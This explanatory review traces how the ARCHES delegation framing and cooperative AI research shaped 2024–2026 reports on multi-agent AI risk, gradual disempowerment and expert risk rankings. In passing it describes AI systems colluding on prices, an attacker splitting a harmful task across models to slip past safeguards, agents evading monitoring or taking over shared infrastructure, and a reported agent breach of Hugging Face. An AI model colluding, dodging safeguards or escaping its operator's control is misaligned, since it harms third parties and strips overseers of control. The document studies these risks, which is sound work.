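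Formal models do not yet settle whether public resistance would slow AI's self-improvement. Jedlička discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model allows for limited resources but no other outside disruption, so it cannot be used to test the effect of public resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model of wages, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. Wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. This may be because the remaining human tasks become more valuable while they limit total output, until too few are left to employ everyone. If actual wages followed this path, several years of rising wages would be little evidence for or against the gradual disempowerment thesis.

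For the same reason, the long stability of labour's share of American GDP is only weak evidence against the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as well, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how much people had delegated, but a company that let AI make most of its decisions might still be able to take them back. Testing for permanent disempowerment would also require finding out what happened when people tried to take decisions back.

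## How the delegation framing entered the risk reports of 2024 to 2026

Five years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Critch and Krueger asked in ARCHES how people could keep a place in an economy of AI systems. This question is one of the paper's 29 research directions, of which twelve concern one principal with one system and only four concern many principals with many systems. Later risk reports cite ARCHES, but some draw more on cooperative AI, a neighbouring field that developed at the same time.

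### The research ARCHES proposed

The four multi/multi directions cover comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension is harder with several principals because each wants to understand the others' systems while keeping its own private. Critch and Krueger suggest working out how much data, bandwidth or processing power a group would need to build an AI system that could permanently take control away from humanity. Developers above that threshold would have to register and accept outside audits. Some American farming rules similarly apply only above a certain land area or amount of stored fuel. The drawback is that many developers might stop just short of the threshold, as drivers keep close to the speed limit.

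For instruction, they propose that AI systems learn the unwritten terms of a social contract. In their example, Alice offers to have her employer buy goods from Bob's company at an inflated price. Bob's shareholders would gain, but he refuses because Alice would be betraying her employer. A system that served only Bob's shareholders would accept. Learning these terms would therefore protect third parties such as Alice's employer, whom the delegation grid leaves out.

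One approach to control would stop people from modifying their own AI systems in ways that endanger everyone else, for example by making the code hard to understand. That could also make a dangerous system harder to repair.

The remaining direction is about people being replaced. A business owner writes a blog to attract clients, but competitors pay specialists to get their pages ranked higher by search engines. She hires specialists too, first for the layout, then for the headlines, and eventually for whole posts. Critch and Krueger analyse such cases using program equilibrium, in which two players each submit a computer program to act for them and neither, after seeing the other's program, wants to replace their own. In a "human-compatible equilibrium", a person could hold one of the two roles and nobody would gain by putting a machine there instead.

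People might lose their role in the economy because they are slower or make worse decisions, but also because nobody can read their minds. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Critch showed in 2019 for programs that prove theorems about each other. People can't offer that kind of proof, so an economy of highly cooperative machines might exclude them because they are hard to trust.

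In the blog story, the owner gives up her role because she would lose clients if she kept it. This can happen even if every AI system serves its owner and cooperates well with the others. So the incentive account was already part of the multi/multi research programme in 2020.

### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field for situations in which people or machines could all become better off but find it hard to do so. It was published in December 2020, six months after ARCHES, but its first draft was written in August 2019, ten months before ARCHES. The two projects developed in parallel, with some contact between them. Critch thanks Dafoe for editorial feedback on ARCHES, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch.

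"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" lists four things that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a driver in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes. The driver in the next lane would make room, but only for someone who won't stay in the gap. The two drivers may understand each other and still fail to cooperate, because the first has no way to make a binding promise to keep moving.

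Comprehension, instruction and control describe how people deal with the systems they delegate to. The four requirements of cooperative AI describe how the members of any group deal with one another, whether they are people, organisations or machines. Research on cooperative AI can therefore cover a pandemic treaty that involves no delegation to AI, and ARCHES can cover one person's control over one machine. The two approaches overlap when many AI systems act for many people.

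### Three ways for groups of AI systems to fail

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which separated control failures from cooperation failures, was an early link between these two lines of work and the later risk reports. Lewis Hammond, who co-wrote it, then led a much larger project at the Cooperative AI Foundation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the AI systems' goals and by whether people want the systems to cooperate.

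| Failure | The systems' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars block an ambulance by pulling over to different sides |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Fishing fleets empty a lake they share |
| Collusion | Usually different but overlapping | Competition | Sellers' programs keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues tested a version of the ambulance example. They trained one language model to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers gave the models incompatible habits, the test shows that such habits can be harmful but not how often real cars would have them.

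They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. More capable systems could make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from the systems' goals. An assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. People already had an incentive to do this, but they would rarely bother to make so many calls, and AI makes it much easier. The assistant serves its user well, but if everyone has one, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use.

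The GovSim benchmark tested 15 language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, so they still count incentives among the causes.

Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome that the systems could improve for at least one of them without making another worse off, as long as the systems' goals differ. When two firms both give up human review, the result counts as conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually in the assurance game, so no one can tell from the label whether to improve the systems or change the incentives.

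Collusion is a more useful addition to the delegation grid. Hammond and colleagues describe it as usually secret cooperation at someone else's expense, so the classification includes overcharged buyers even though they delegated nothing. Someone still has to decide when cooperation is unwelcome, and can't do so by looking at the sellers' goals.

They present their attention to collusion as a departure from earlier work on cooperative AI, but Dafoe and colleagues had already included a short section on exclusion and collusion. They also write that the higher margins at German petrol stations "strongly suggest" that pricing algorithms had adapted to collude. This claim goes further than the evidence, since the researchers who measured the margins never saw the software.

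### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. They consider the factors largely independent of the systems' exact incentives.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: one party knows something another doesn't | A trading program learned to raise its profits by manipulating a financial benchmark that misled other traders |
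| Network effects: connections spread or magnify small changes | GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles repeatedly, and its correct answers to questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
| Selection pressures: training or competition favours harmful traits | When successful strategies passed to later generations of agents, Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time and Gemini agents often under 60% |
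| Destabilising dynamics: systems react to each other and the effects build up | Two simple pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust: promises are too weak, or threats too rigid | The Soviet Perimeter system would have ensured a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated, with little chance of stopping it |
| Emergent agency: a group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
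| Multi-agent security: several systems open new routes for attack | Two language models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while single models managed less than 3% |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Emergent agency is the only one without a case study, and Hammond and colleagues call it somewhat speculative. The newspaper and textbook examples involve quite simple systems, but they clearly show how a small error or reaction can build up.

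In this work, "multi-agent" means multiple AI systems, while the first "multi" in "multi/multi" means multiple principals. In the vulnerable code example, one attacker gives the hard part of a task to a capable model with strong safeguards and the openly harmful part to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. This is a single/multi case in which the delegation succeeds. Perimeter was a single automated system belonging to a single government, although it mattered only because another government also had nuclear weapons.

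Hammond and colleagues consider the number of principals when they discuss miscoordination. One principal might divide a task among several agents because the task is too complex for one agent, or so that the others can continue if one fails. Several principals can also have nearly the same goal, as when two driverless cars both need to avoid a collision. But Hammond and colleagues do not use the number of principals to classify cases into the three types of failure.

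They leave out any risk that could arise in much the same way with only one AI system. This excludes many structural harms, such as a landlord's software using competitors' data to raise rents, or a government using AI to find a rival's submarines.

They list the flash crash of 2010 under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under any of the three failures. That seems right, because the high-frequency traders' programs were not working toward a joint result. Critch and Krueger use the crash as an example of a multi/multi case. If it need not be a failure of cooperation, "the systems coordinated badly" is too loose a description of what goes wrong in such cases.

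### What the 2025 reports took from ARCHES

Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and the paper on delegation games for the point that conflict can occur even if every AI system is aligned with its own principal. When they review related work, they credit Critch with framing catastrophic risks in terms of delegation and responsibility. They find his stories illuminating but prefer "more concrete examples at a more modest scale".

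However, they name a 2019 paper by David Manheim as the most similar work to theirs, and place their topic close to cooperative AI. Three of their co-authors, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, had also written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They use the economists' word "principal", as Dafoe and colleagues did, while ARCHES uses "stakeholder". The word is too common to prove much by itself, but together with the shared authors it suggests that cooperative AI influenced them more than the delegation grid did. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) continues this line of work and cites both works.

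*Gradual Disempowerment* has a more direct link to ARCHES, because Krueger helped write both. Its first author, Jan Kulveit, also contributed to the multi-agent report. The worry that people will lose their economic roles resembles the story of the business owner and her blog, and in both works competition drives the change. But *Gradual Disempowerment* adds an argument that doesn't depend on how many principals or systems there are, which is that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Shared authorship makes influence likely but doesn't show which ideas came from ARCHES.

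Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety made less use of the delegation framing, citing Critch and Krueger's category of multi/multi failures only as a source of examples. Its definition of structural risk is closer to the 2019 test that Dafoe, a co-author of the paper, helped devise. The paper names incentives and culture as the main drivers of structural risk, rather than poor delegation.

Dafoe and the paper's first author, Rohin Shah, both appear in the acknowledgements of ARCHES, Shah for at least three hours of conversation about existential risk. So they knew the delegation framing well and still chose a different definition. This is only weak evidence against the strong form of the delegation claim, because they were organising a company's safety research and had decided to leave structural risks out of it.

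### How experts ranked the risks

By 2026 multi-agent risk had become a standard entry in lists of AI dangers. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that draws on 74 earlier frameworks, sorts most of its 1,725 risks into 24 categories, and multi-agent risk is one of them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate all 24 categories. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

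The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold than the extinction that ARCHES was about. Assuming governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the experts gave every category more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five categories more than 10%. Multi-agent risk was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

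Competition between AI developers or states is a separate category, and it tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions. These ratings support the incentive account less than they first appear to, because the category covers only races to build and deploy AI, and the experts rated how bad each risk was, not which theory explained it. A race could also lead companies to release many poorly tested systems that interact badly, which would be a disaster in both categories.

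The figures suggest a lot of overlap. With precautions, five risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the other nineteen each had a more than 5% chance. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be at least 1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹, or about 78%. If that seems too high, many of the categories probably describe the same disasters. Multi-agent risk is especially likely to overlap with others because it describes how a harm happens, while a category such as false information describes the harm itself. Its rating is therefore little guide to how many of the other disasters would involve AI systems interacting.

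The experts Saeri and colleagues asked also thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which the people who could prevent a harm don't suffer most of it. This incentive problem affects third parties as well as principals. The experts' answers also show that they can say who ought to act on a risk even when nobody is to blame for it yet.

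The study's many authors include Chandler Smith and The Anh Han, who helped write the 2025 multi-agent report, and Oliver Sourbut, who led the work on delegation games. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because a core team of five ran the project and many of the other authors took part as experts. Saeri and colleagues took their categories from the repository.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

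Companies that deploy AI agents need to know what they can control themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, provides a framework for working this out. The framework has three tiers, based on how much governance the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, such as an insurer whose agents process claims together. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared marketplace or platform, but none can change the whole system alone. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties on the internet, and no central authority governs them all.

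The first tier corresponds roughly to single/multi delegation, and the other two separate cases that the grid groups together as multi/multi. For example, the flash crash and Critch's flash war are both multi/multi, but only the crash involved an exchange that could halt trading.

Reid and colleagues also keep incentives as a cause. In the federated tier, they expect new failures to come from organisations whose interests differ. They leave out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so they cover only some of the ways those interests could cause harm. For each risk they cover, they say who is in a position to act, or that nobody is. This is more helpful to a regulator than counting principals and systems, though it doesn't settle who is to blame.

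The framework's connection to earlier work is mostly indirect. Reid and colleagues wrote it as a follow-up to a report on risk analysis for multi-agent systems, and they thank Saeri for comments. Like Hammond and colleagues, they use the terms "risk factors" and "failure modes", but engineers used both long before either report. Their tiers also resemble the delegation grid, but a shared problem explains this better than borrowing does, since anyone who manages AI agents soon has to ask whose agents they are.

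OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a month before the framework appeared, shows why an organisation may need to plan for more than one tier. OpenAI ran every agent, which would normally count as singular governance, but the agents did not stay within its systems. Reid and colleagues do consider agents that evade monitoring or take over shared infrastructure. A company that prepared only for the tier where it meant to keep its agents would have no agreement with other companies on how to stop them.
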